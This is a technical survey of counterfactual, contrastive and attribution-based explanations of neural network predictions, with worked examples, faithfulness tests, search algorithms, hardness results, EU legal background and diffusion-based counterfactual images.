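# Counterfactual and comparative explanations of neural network predictions

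## Questions that a list of important features leaves open

Counterfactual and comparative explanations explain a neural network's output by comparison with an alternative, which can be a changed input, a different output, a second input, or another layer of the same network. They are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. A neural network computes its output from an input through successive layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Reading the weights therefore explains very little, so researchers have looked for shorter explanations of why a network produced a particular output.

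The most common short explanation of a prediction is an attribution, which gives each feature of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a column in a table, a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. That output is often a logit, the raw score a model gives a class or a word before it turns its scores into probabilities.

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to some alternative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare the outcome with what happens when the cause is absent. Most networks cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so researchers mask the feature by replacing it with a neutral value, called the baseline. The baseline is often black for images and a vector of zeros for text. Researchers can also delete a word from a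 text model's input, since the model accepts sentences of varying length, as Camburu (2020) notes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prefer to average the model's output over the values the missing features might take, given the remaining features.

### Three ways to compute an attribution

Take a function small enough to work by hand:

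f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

Let x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The output is 2 + 2·9 = 20, and masking gives three other outputs.

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 |
| both | 20 |

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players. One adds them to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much the output rises when a given feature arrives, and averages the rises. For n features, with v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present, the score of feature i is

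φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In the example, x₁ raises the output by 2 if it arrives first and by 20 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 11. Feature x₂ adds nothing if it arrives first and 18 if it arrives second, which makes 9.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up to the model's output, only Shapley values both give a missing feature a score of zero and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which one has to sample.

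Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the many orders with a single straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point on the path one takes the gradient, that is, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. The score is the average gradient along the path times the distance the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

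The point a fraction α of the way along the path is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ there is 1 + x₂² = 1 + 9α², which averages 4 over the path. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives 8. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 12α², which also averages 4, and multiplying by 3 gives 12. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually approximate the integral well enough. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that this is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Others then found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies within a stated class of methods.

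Relevance propagation works backwards through the network itself. It takes the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down layer by layer, so that each unit hands to the units below it exactly what it received. In a basic version, unit i receives from each unit j above it a share in proportion to what it had sent up:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j. In the example, the final addition received 2 directly from x₁ and 18 from the product x₁·x₂², so the 20 units of relevance split into 2 and 18. The product is harder, because its factors have no natural shares. The same problem arose when researchers extended the method to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. These multiply attention weights by other values, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer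 Language Models* (2025) describes the need for new rules at such points.

Suppose the rule shares relevance equally among the factors. If the network squares x₂ first and then multiplies by x₁, each of the two factors gets 9, and the totals for x₁ and x₂ are 11 and 9. If it multiplies x₁, x₂ and x₂ in one step, each of the three factors gets 6, and the totals are 8 and 12. Both versions compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation for this reason, arguing that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attribution.

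All these pairs add up to 20 and differ only in how they divide the 18 units that appear when both features are present. The Shapley value splits those units equally, while integrated gradients give x₂ twice as much as x₁ because x₂ enters the product squared. The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. With a baseline of x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, both methods return 0 and 18, since x₁ no longer differs from its baseline. Methods also disagree beyond toy functions. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and, as Sarpong and Commey report, found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Much of that disagreement reflects different choices of baseline, path or masking and reveals little about the model.

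### What the scores do not settle

Masking x₂ lowers the output to 2, all of it due to x₁, so both methods then give x₁ an importance of 2. If x₁ is masked instead, x₂ has an importance of 0. The original scores, 11 and 9 for Shapley values and 8 and 12 for integrated gradients, don't determine these results, because other functions with the same scores respond differently to masking. The linear function 5.5x₁ + 3x₂ also yields 20 at this input, with Shapley values of 11 and 9, but the score of x₁ stays at 11 when x₂ is masked. Similarly, 4x₁ + 4x₂ yields 20 with integrated gradients scores of 8 and 12, and the score of x₁ stays at 8 when x₂ is masked.

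Camburu makes a similar point with an imaginary model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. For a review that calls a film both good and nice, the output is 0.7, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Deleting "good" from this review doesn't change the output, and deleting "nice" lowers it by only 0.1, but a reader who saw only the Shapley values might conclude that the model needed both words.

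*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and consider the model explained, while the decision-makers still want to know how a feasible intervention would change the prediction. More generally, a list of scores leaves these questions open.

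- What is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output?
- How can one change a photograph or a sentence in this way and still end up with something that could occur as a real input?
- When a language model itself names a change that would have altered its answer, is it right?
- Why did the model produce this output rather than a particular other one?
- How much of the output do features produce only jointly?
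- How does the presence of one feature change the importance of another, and is the effect the same in reverse?
- What do two inputs have in common for the model, and where do they differ?
- How does the explanation change from one layer of the network to the next?
- Can attribution scores answer counterfactual questions after all, given that Bilodeau and colleagues have proved a theorem about their limits?
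- Do any of these explanations help a person predict what the model will do?

### Counterfactuals and contrasts

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that shows how the input must differ for the output to differ. In the worked example, lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 cuts the output to 10, and so does lowering x₂ from 3 to 2. A reader would not expect this from either pair of scores.

A contrastive explanation keeps the input fixed and compares the output the model gave, called the target, with another it might have given, called the foil. Suppose f is the target's logit and the foil's logit is x₁·x₂², or 18. The target's logit is higher by 2, and this difference comes entirely from x₁, although x₂ strongly affects both logits.

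The case for contrastive explanations comes largely from outside computer science. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not simply why P happened, though they often leave Q unstated. The philosopher Peter Lipton had argued in 1990 that such a question can be easier to answer than a plain "why". As *Explainable AI* (2017) recounts his argument, the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases, not a full list of causes.

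Whether a cause explains an event depends on the foil, the alternative the event is compared with. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

Some philosophers doubt that all causal explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) discusses one of them, Ruben, who thinks that traditional theories can handle the cases that are. This matters little for the design of explanation methods, since a contrast may be useful even if not every "why" contains one. A more practical reservation is that Miller's evidence concerns how people explain things to one another, which does not by itself show that contrasts help them understand a network.

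### Faithfulness and how to test it

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes or does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for it, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

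Real methods can fail in the same way. Guided backpropagation produces heat maps for image classifiers. Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values, the maps looked much the same. So asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

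Some tests of an explanation remove features from the input and measure how far the output drops. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the features that the explanation picks out are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, and it should be small. The two measures can favour different explanations. For example, Camburu's model gives an output of 0.9 for a review that calls a film "nice" and then "very good". Keeping only "nice" gives 0.7, a drop of 0.2, while keeping only "very" gives 0, a drop of 0.9, so "nice" is the better explanation by sufficiency. But removing "nice" changes nothing, while removing "very" lowers the output to 0.7, so "very" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

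Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three standard measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. They argue that the measures test different claims. Highlighting a word may mean that the output depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the output, and evaluators have to decide which claim they are testing before they measure anything.

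A second weakness of removal is that an image with a blacked-out region may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall merely because the input is strange. Hooker and colleagues respond by retraining the model on data without the supposedly important features, but this takes a lot of computation and means testing a new model instead of the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines faithfulness to require that training has prepared the model for the removals being tested.

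With ordinary data nobody knows which features a network relies on, so in another kind of test researchers build a case where they do. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), the experimenters add a solid block of colour, one colour per class, to a share of the training images, and train a separate classifier for each share from 0 to 100 per cent. As the share rises, the classifiers rely more on the block and lose accuracy on images without it, so a faithful method should give lower scores to the real content of the images.

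A network trained on synthetic data may reach the right label without relying on the features it was meant to use. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs its data with handcrafted models whose workings are known in advance. The correct explanation is then known, but a method that succeeds on a small handmade model may still fail on a large trained one.

The remaining kind of test measures simulatability, which is whether the explanation lets someone predict the model's behaviour. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, a person sees the input and the explanation, but not the model, and guesses the output. In a variant for explanations in words, the person predicts what the model will do on other inputs.

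A simulation test should score people on how well they predict the model's output, not on whether they get the right answer themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The test also needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because people who can solve the task unaided will predict an accurate model fairly well.

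## Finding the smallest input change that alters a prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what change would have reversed an automated decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. They also showed how to find such statements automatically, and many later methods for neural networks build on theirs.

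### The search and the choice of distance

Let f be the trained model, x the original input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual is the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired one. The second penalizes the distance between x′ and x, and λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice, one solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the desired one. The search can use the same software that trains the network, but it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The software computes how the objective changes with each feature and shifts the input slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. This procedure, gradient descent, can get stuck in a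 local minimum, where the objective is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result.

A model scores loan applications by 2x₁ + x₂ − 8 and approves those that score at least zero. An applicant at (2, 3) scores −1 and is refused. With λ = 1, the squared straight-line distance and a step size of 0.05, the first step of the search moves the applicant to (2.2, 3.1), which scores −0.5, and the second to (2.28, 3.14), which scores −0.3. The search settles near (2.33, 3.17), where the score is still −1/6, because the distance term penalizes moving farther from the original input. Raising λ to 10 leaves a score of −1/51, and no finite λ brings it to zero. A counterfactual is valid only if it changes the output as intended, so one has to aim for a score slightly above zero or check the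 result afterwards.

As λ grows, the solution approaches (2.4, 3.2), the nearest point with a score of zero by straight-line distance. If d is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the features, the nearest point is (2.5, 3), because a unit of x₁ raises the score twice as much as a unit of x₂. If the applicant cannot change x₁, x₂ has to rise by 1. Each of these changes is minimal under its own distance measure and restrictions, but an applicant would act on them differently.

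Which change is smallest also depends on the units of each feature. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the size of each feature's change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their median) and adding the results. The same change then counts as smaller in a feature that varies more between people. In the loan example, the recommended change switches from x₁ to x₂ once x₂ varies more than twice as much as x₁.

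They tried several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0, the average. The table shows the results for one student with a predicted score of −0.77. In the data, race is 1 for black and 0 for white.

| Distance | Values allowed for race | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
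|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared straight-line | any | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared straight-line | 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| The same, rescaled by each feature's spread | 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Total change, rescaled by each feature's spread | 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The first search returned a meaningless value of −0.3 for race, and the second returned a grade average far outside the normal range. Only the final search left the grade average unchanged. Its counterfactuals for both black students in the sample changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The three white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the changes that would alter an output.

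### Diversity, plausibility and feasibility

Since several changes may lead to approval, one can offer more than one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ).

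The first two terms again measure the gap to the desired output y and the distance from x, averaged over the set. The third rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. It is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair is 1/(1 + their distance), which equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)² for two counterfactuals a distance D apart. In the loan example, (2.5, 3) and (2, 4) are 1.5 apart by total change and have a diversity of 0.84, while (2.5, 3) and (2.4, 3.2) are 0.3 apart and have a diversity of 0.41. The first pair requires more change overall but gives the applicant two separate options, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine which pair scores better.

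A counterfactual found this way may not describe a possible person. A counterfactual is plausible if it could occur as a real input, whether or not people find the explanation convincing. It is feasible if the person concerned could change to match it. For example, a counterfactual describing a 25-year-old applicant with a steady job is plausible, but it is not feasible for a 40-year-old.

Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, aim for both properties. Experts supply rules, for instance that age never falls and that a higher level of education requires a higher age. An algorithm also estimates from the data which features influence which others, and the method penalises counterfactuals that break the estimated pattern. A further term discourages isolated counterfactuals by comparing the density of the data around each one with the density around its neighbours. Because the rules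 enter the objective as penalties, they favour feasible answers but don't rule out infeasible ones. The estimated influences can also be wrong.

*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods like DiCE query the trained model. Their counterfactuals therefore describe the model's predictions, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes, and found that one woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. In reality, whatever changed her insulin level would probably change her other measurements too, and her actual risk might not match the score. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. They add that treating the features as independent makes sense when someone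 only wants to check whether a wrong entry in their data affected the decision.

### Why the same search yields adversarial examples

These examples have a handful of individually meaningful features. The same search on an image classifier tends to return a picture that looks identical to the original but receives a different label. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and security researchers had been constructing them for years to fool networks. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods overlap, since DeepFool, a well-known attack, also searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification.

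Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2014 why such tiny changes are enough. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the difference between two classes' logits is roughly linear near this image, with weights of about 0.01. Shifting every number by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction favours the other class moves the difference by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.5. This can easily change the label, though nobody could see the shifts. Minimising the total change instead would concentrate it in a few pixels, which would be no more informative to a person than faint noise.

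An adversarial example is a faithful explanation because the network really does change its output, but it tells people nothing they can use. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the changes mean. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent. Freiesleben (2020) disputes the equivalence in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* and names two formal differences. First, an adversarial example must make the model wrong, while a counterfactual's new label may be correct, as when a higher income really does make an applicant a better risk. Second, they differ in how strictly each must stay close to the original input.

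The two sides accept that the algorithms overlap, so their disagreement is partly about definitions. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. A better distance function doesn't solve the problem for images, because no simple formula captures which pictures could be real. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for x′ to be possible as it is for x′ to be close to the original input, and that images needed further research. That research has since turned to generative models.

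### Features that must stay absent

A narrower search only adds features to the input. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from medicine, where a doctor may diagnose flu because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. With sputum and chills, the diagnosis might have been pneumonia. The absent symptoms are pertinent negatives, features that must be absent for the classification to hold. The method also finds pertinent positives, a minimal set of present features that is enough by itself for the same classification.

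To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition δ that minimises

c · loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The loss is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once that other class leads by a chosen margin. The two middle terms, the total change and the squared straight-line distance, keep the additions few and small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild real images. It rebuilds images unlike its training data badly, so the last term penalises additions that produce such images.

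For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, whose presence would make the network classify the digit as a 5. An attribution method that scores only the existing strokes cannot highlight this line. Using the autoencoder made the strokes that turned one digit into another, such as a 4 into a 9, much more pronounced. Restricting the search to additions also makes it less like an adversarial attack, which can also remove parts of the input. But the method must define what counts as absent, and treating black as the absence of signal works better for white digits than for photographs.

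Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained a network that sorts a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. Experts agreed that the company would otherwise have blocked the invoice. Across 45 invoices, the experts accepted 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2 per cent of the explanations from relevance propagation and 86.6 per cent of those from LIME, which scores features by fitting a simple model around the input. The difference between pertinent positives and relevance propagation amounts to about one invoice. Expert approval also does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

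A more direct check was to add each pertinent negative to its input and run the network again. The class changed every time on all three datasets, as expected, since the method selects additions that change the class. On the third dataset, which consisted of brain scans, the classifier distinguished autistic from other subjects with only about 61 per cent accuracy. Its pertinent negatives agreed with earlier findings about autism, but an explanation of such a weak classifier is poor evidence about brains.

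### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one. Such a guarantee is easy to get for some models, including single decision trees. For networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in reasonable time, and most researchers believe none exists.

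Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) proved in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that getting near the optimum is no easier in the worst case than finding it. They consider the weighted objective of Wachter and colleagues for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and binary inputs. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best value, where n is the number of units and p is any polynomial. The proof starts from logical formulas for which it is hard to tell whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them. For each formula, one can build a network that reaches the desired output only on a satisfying assignment, with an enormous penalty for missing that output. Even a very rough approximation would then show whether the formula has a solution.

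Explaining one prediction can be harder than explaining a model's behaviour in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies the smallest set of features that, when varied at random, changes the prediction with at least a given probability. For a single input, Bassan, Huang and Katz show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size. When averaging over all the inputs in a fixed dataset, efficient algorithms can come within a constant factor, even for neural networks. This is because two properties hold on average that do not hold for single inputs. Letting another feature vary never makes a change of prediction less likely, and each feature raises that likelihood by less when added to a larger set. An algorithm can therefore build a good set one feature at a time.

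These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to search than one that encodes a logical puzzle. Artelt and colleagues make this point themselves and suggest aiming for useful counterfactuals rather than the best ones. Their theorems also cover only discrete inputs, and most of the theory for continuous features, such as pixel brightness or income, is still missing.

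### The state of search in deep networks

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches in many directions at once and keeps every candidate within the constraints.

DASH begins by changing one feature at a time. It uses the network's weights to compute the fastest rate at which each feature could change the output, then divides the gap between the output and the threshold by this rate to get the shortest step that could close the gap. For the loan applicant, the gap is 1 and the rates are 2 and 1, so the steps are 0.5 in x₁ and 1 in x₂, and either step alone reaches the threshold. In a deep network, most first steps fall short. DASH ranks these attempts by the distance already moved and the estimated distance remaining, then takes gradient steps from the most promising ones. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a gradient step within one piece can land exactly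 on the decision boundary. DASH also applies the gradients it finds along the way to the original input, in case a more direct route exists. After at most ten rounds, it moves the best result back towards the original for as long as the result stays valid.

Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine other fast methods on four datasets about credit, income and criminal justice, using networks of 2 to 32 layers. Across 9,000 cases, DASH had a 94.6 per cent success rate, where success meant finding a valid counterfactual that met the constraints and whose distance from the original input was within 5 per cent of the smallest found by any method. Its median time was 0.061 seconds. The next best method, PGD-bisect, which adapts a standard adversarial attack by moving the result back towards the original, succeeded in 41.1 per cent of cases and took 0.298 seconds. It found an acceptable counterfactual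 in 93.6 per cent of cases, but often one too far from the original to count as a success. Two other attacks, DeepFool and FAB, mostly returned points that changed the prediction but broke the constraints.

The closest counterfactual that any fast method finds may not be the closest that exists, so comparing DASH with an exact solver is a better check. In 3,448 cases, an exact solver finished and certified the closest counterfactual, and DASH came within 1 per cent of that optimum in 82.7 per cent of them. These cases come from networks of at most eight layers because exact solvers are too slow for deeper ones.

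DASH's lead varies by dataset, depth and distance measure. When Pal and colleagues split the results by all three, DASH beat the strongest competitor in 36 of 60 combinations and tied in three. On gene-expression data, with a network of more than 100,000 parameters, DASH outperformed the other methods when distance was measured as total change. Its GPU version succeeded in 72.0 per cent of cases, compared with 28.7 per cent for the next best method. PGD-bisect did better under the other two measures. It succeeded in 100 per cent of cases under both, while DASH reached 76.0 per cent under straight-line distance and 87.3 per cent when distance was the largest change in any one feature. Attacks remain strong where all features are continuous. The gene-expression network is large for this line of work but tiny compared with current image and language models.

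### Properties that cannot hold together

Better algorithms can't remove conflicts between the properties people want counterfactual explanations to have. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine such properties as axioms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* and prove that seven combinations of them can't be satisfied together.

One of these combinations requires that an explanation always exist, mention only values that differ from the person's current ones, and guarantee a different output whatever the remaining features are. A simple classifier with two switches shows that these three demands can't always be met together. It outputs "yes" if the switches are in different positions and "no" if they are in the same position. Both are off, so the output is "no". Turning one switch on changes the output only if the other stays off, and turning both on leaves the output at "no",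 so no explanation meets the second and third demands.

An explanation can also name a part of the current input for which any change would alter the output. Such explanations are short because they don't list the alternative values, but sometimes none exists. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a model that suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. Hot weather would change the suggestion, but mild weather wouldn't. Likewise, only some other activities would change it, and changing both features can still lead to the cinema.

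Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing methods belong to the same type. Explanations of this type always exist, but they guarantee a different output only if everything else stays the same. If the loan applicant raises x₁ to 2.5 but x₂ falls from 3 to 2.9, the applicant scores −0.1 and is refused again. When the changes are restricted to those a person can actually make, an explanation is no longer guaranteed to exist.

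### Instability and manipulation

The model may also change. By the time an applicant has raised their income, the lender may have retrained the model, and the earlier counterfactual may no longer lead to approval. One can look for a counterfactual that remains valid for every likely variation of the model, but Artelt and colleagues list this problem as NP-hard for ReLU networks too.

A dishonest owner can train a model to exploit the search for counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks a lender's model for bias by comparing the average size of the changes that counterfactuals require from each group. They train a model that passes this audit, along with a small perturbation, which is a fixed set of changes to the features. When the owner adds this perturbation to the data of people in the favoured group,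 the search finds counterfactuals that require much smaller changes. The training also rewards accuracy, so the model still predicts well.

The manipulation relies on local minima. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) explains that gradient descent from the original input reaches a distant minimum, while the same search from the perturbed input reaches a near one. With an ordinary distance measure, such as the total change, the true minimum distances cannot differ so much, because a counterfactual's distance from the original input is at most its distance from the perturbed input plus the size of the perturbation. The distant counterfactuals in the audit were therefore far from minimal, and an auditor could have discovered this with a more thorough search. Random restarts help, and methods like DASH might too, but only an exact solver can certify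 that no closer counterfactual exists, and exact solvers don't scale to large networks.

### From the GDPR to the Court of Justice

Counterfactuals entered this field partly as a legal proposal. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The law mentions such an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding. They recommended counterfactuals anyway, because these could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, without requiring a company to disclose how its system works.

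The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read the law more generously. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR's right of access entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

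The Court said that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it tells the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, but the Court treated it as one acceptable form of explanation, not a requirement. The Court also did not mention a nearest counterfactual or specify how to measure distance, so a company that explains its decisions this way still chooses which of many possible changes to report.

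## Producing realistic counterfactual images and texts

The search method of Wachter and colleagues rarely produces an informative image when it is applied directly to pixels. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They searched for changes that would make the network classify a 9 as a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Another pixel-based method, which looks for inputs the network classifies with high confidence, returned something like an adversarial example. Only a search that used a generative model produced a plausible 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

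Text poses a further difficulty because words are discrete. A language network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and gradient descent can shift those numbers to values that don't correspond to any word. Suppose the vector is a single number, −1 for "dull" and 1 for "gripping", and a classifier labels a review positive when the number exceeds −0.4. Starting from "dull", gradient descent stops just above −0.4, where the nearest word is still "dull". One could force each vector to jump to that of another word, but replacing words independently soon makes the text ungrammatical.

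### Searching only among realistic inputs

A generative model is a network that has learned to produce new examples resembling its training data. Many such models turn a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image g(z). One can then search over codes instead of pixels:

min over z:  loss(f(g(z)), y′) + λ · d(g(z), x).

Every candidate is now an output of the generator, so it looks about as realistic as the generator's other images.

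In a toy example, every real photograph has two equally bright pixels, x₁ and x₂. A classifier labels a photograph "day" if 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 is at least zero. The photograph (0.4, 0.4) scores −0.2, so it is not labeled "day". The nearest point that is labeled "day" is (0.46, 0.38), which can't be a real photograph because its pixels differ. The generator g(z) = (z, z) produces only equal pixels, and the nearest counterfactual it can produce is (0.5, 0.5).

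This counterfactual is realistic, but it brightens the second pixel, which lowers the score for "day". A different classifier, x₁ + x₂ − 1, treats both pixels alike and has the same realistic counterfactual, so we cannot tell the two classifiers apart from the generator's output.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use one for this purpose. Their method, DiME, starts by adding noise to the original image x:

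zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and αₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. DiME has 200 steps available but adds noise only up to step 60. The coarse layout of the picture survives, while the finer details can change.

The method then removes the noise. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for a slightly cleaner image. Without steering, this would usually lead back to something like the original. DiME therefore shifts the mean before drawing the next image:

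zₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ(zₜ) − Σ(zₜ) · ∇L, Σ(zₜ)),

L = λ_c · (classification loss for the new class) + λ_p · (perceptual distance from x).

The first part of L pulls the image towards the new class, and the second keeps it near the original. The classifier has learned only from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore fully denoises the image at every step, computes the gradient on the clean result, and divides that gradient by √αₜ to apply it to the noisy image.

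If a pixel has brightness 0.5, αₜ is 0.64 and the noise is 0.2, the noisy pixel is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.52. The diffusion model might then predict a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 0.01 for the next step. If the classification part of L has a gradient of −6 for this pixel and the distance part a gradient of 2, the total is −4. Dividing by 0.8 gives −5, and subtracting 0.01 · (−5) from the mean raises it to 0.56. The method draws a new value around 0.56 and continues until no noise is left. If the label hasn't changed by then, it starts again with a larger λ_c.

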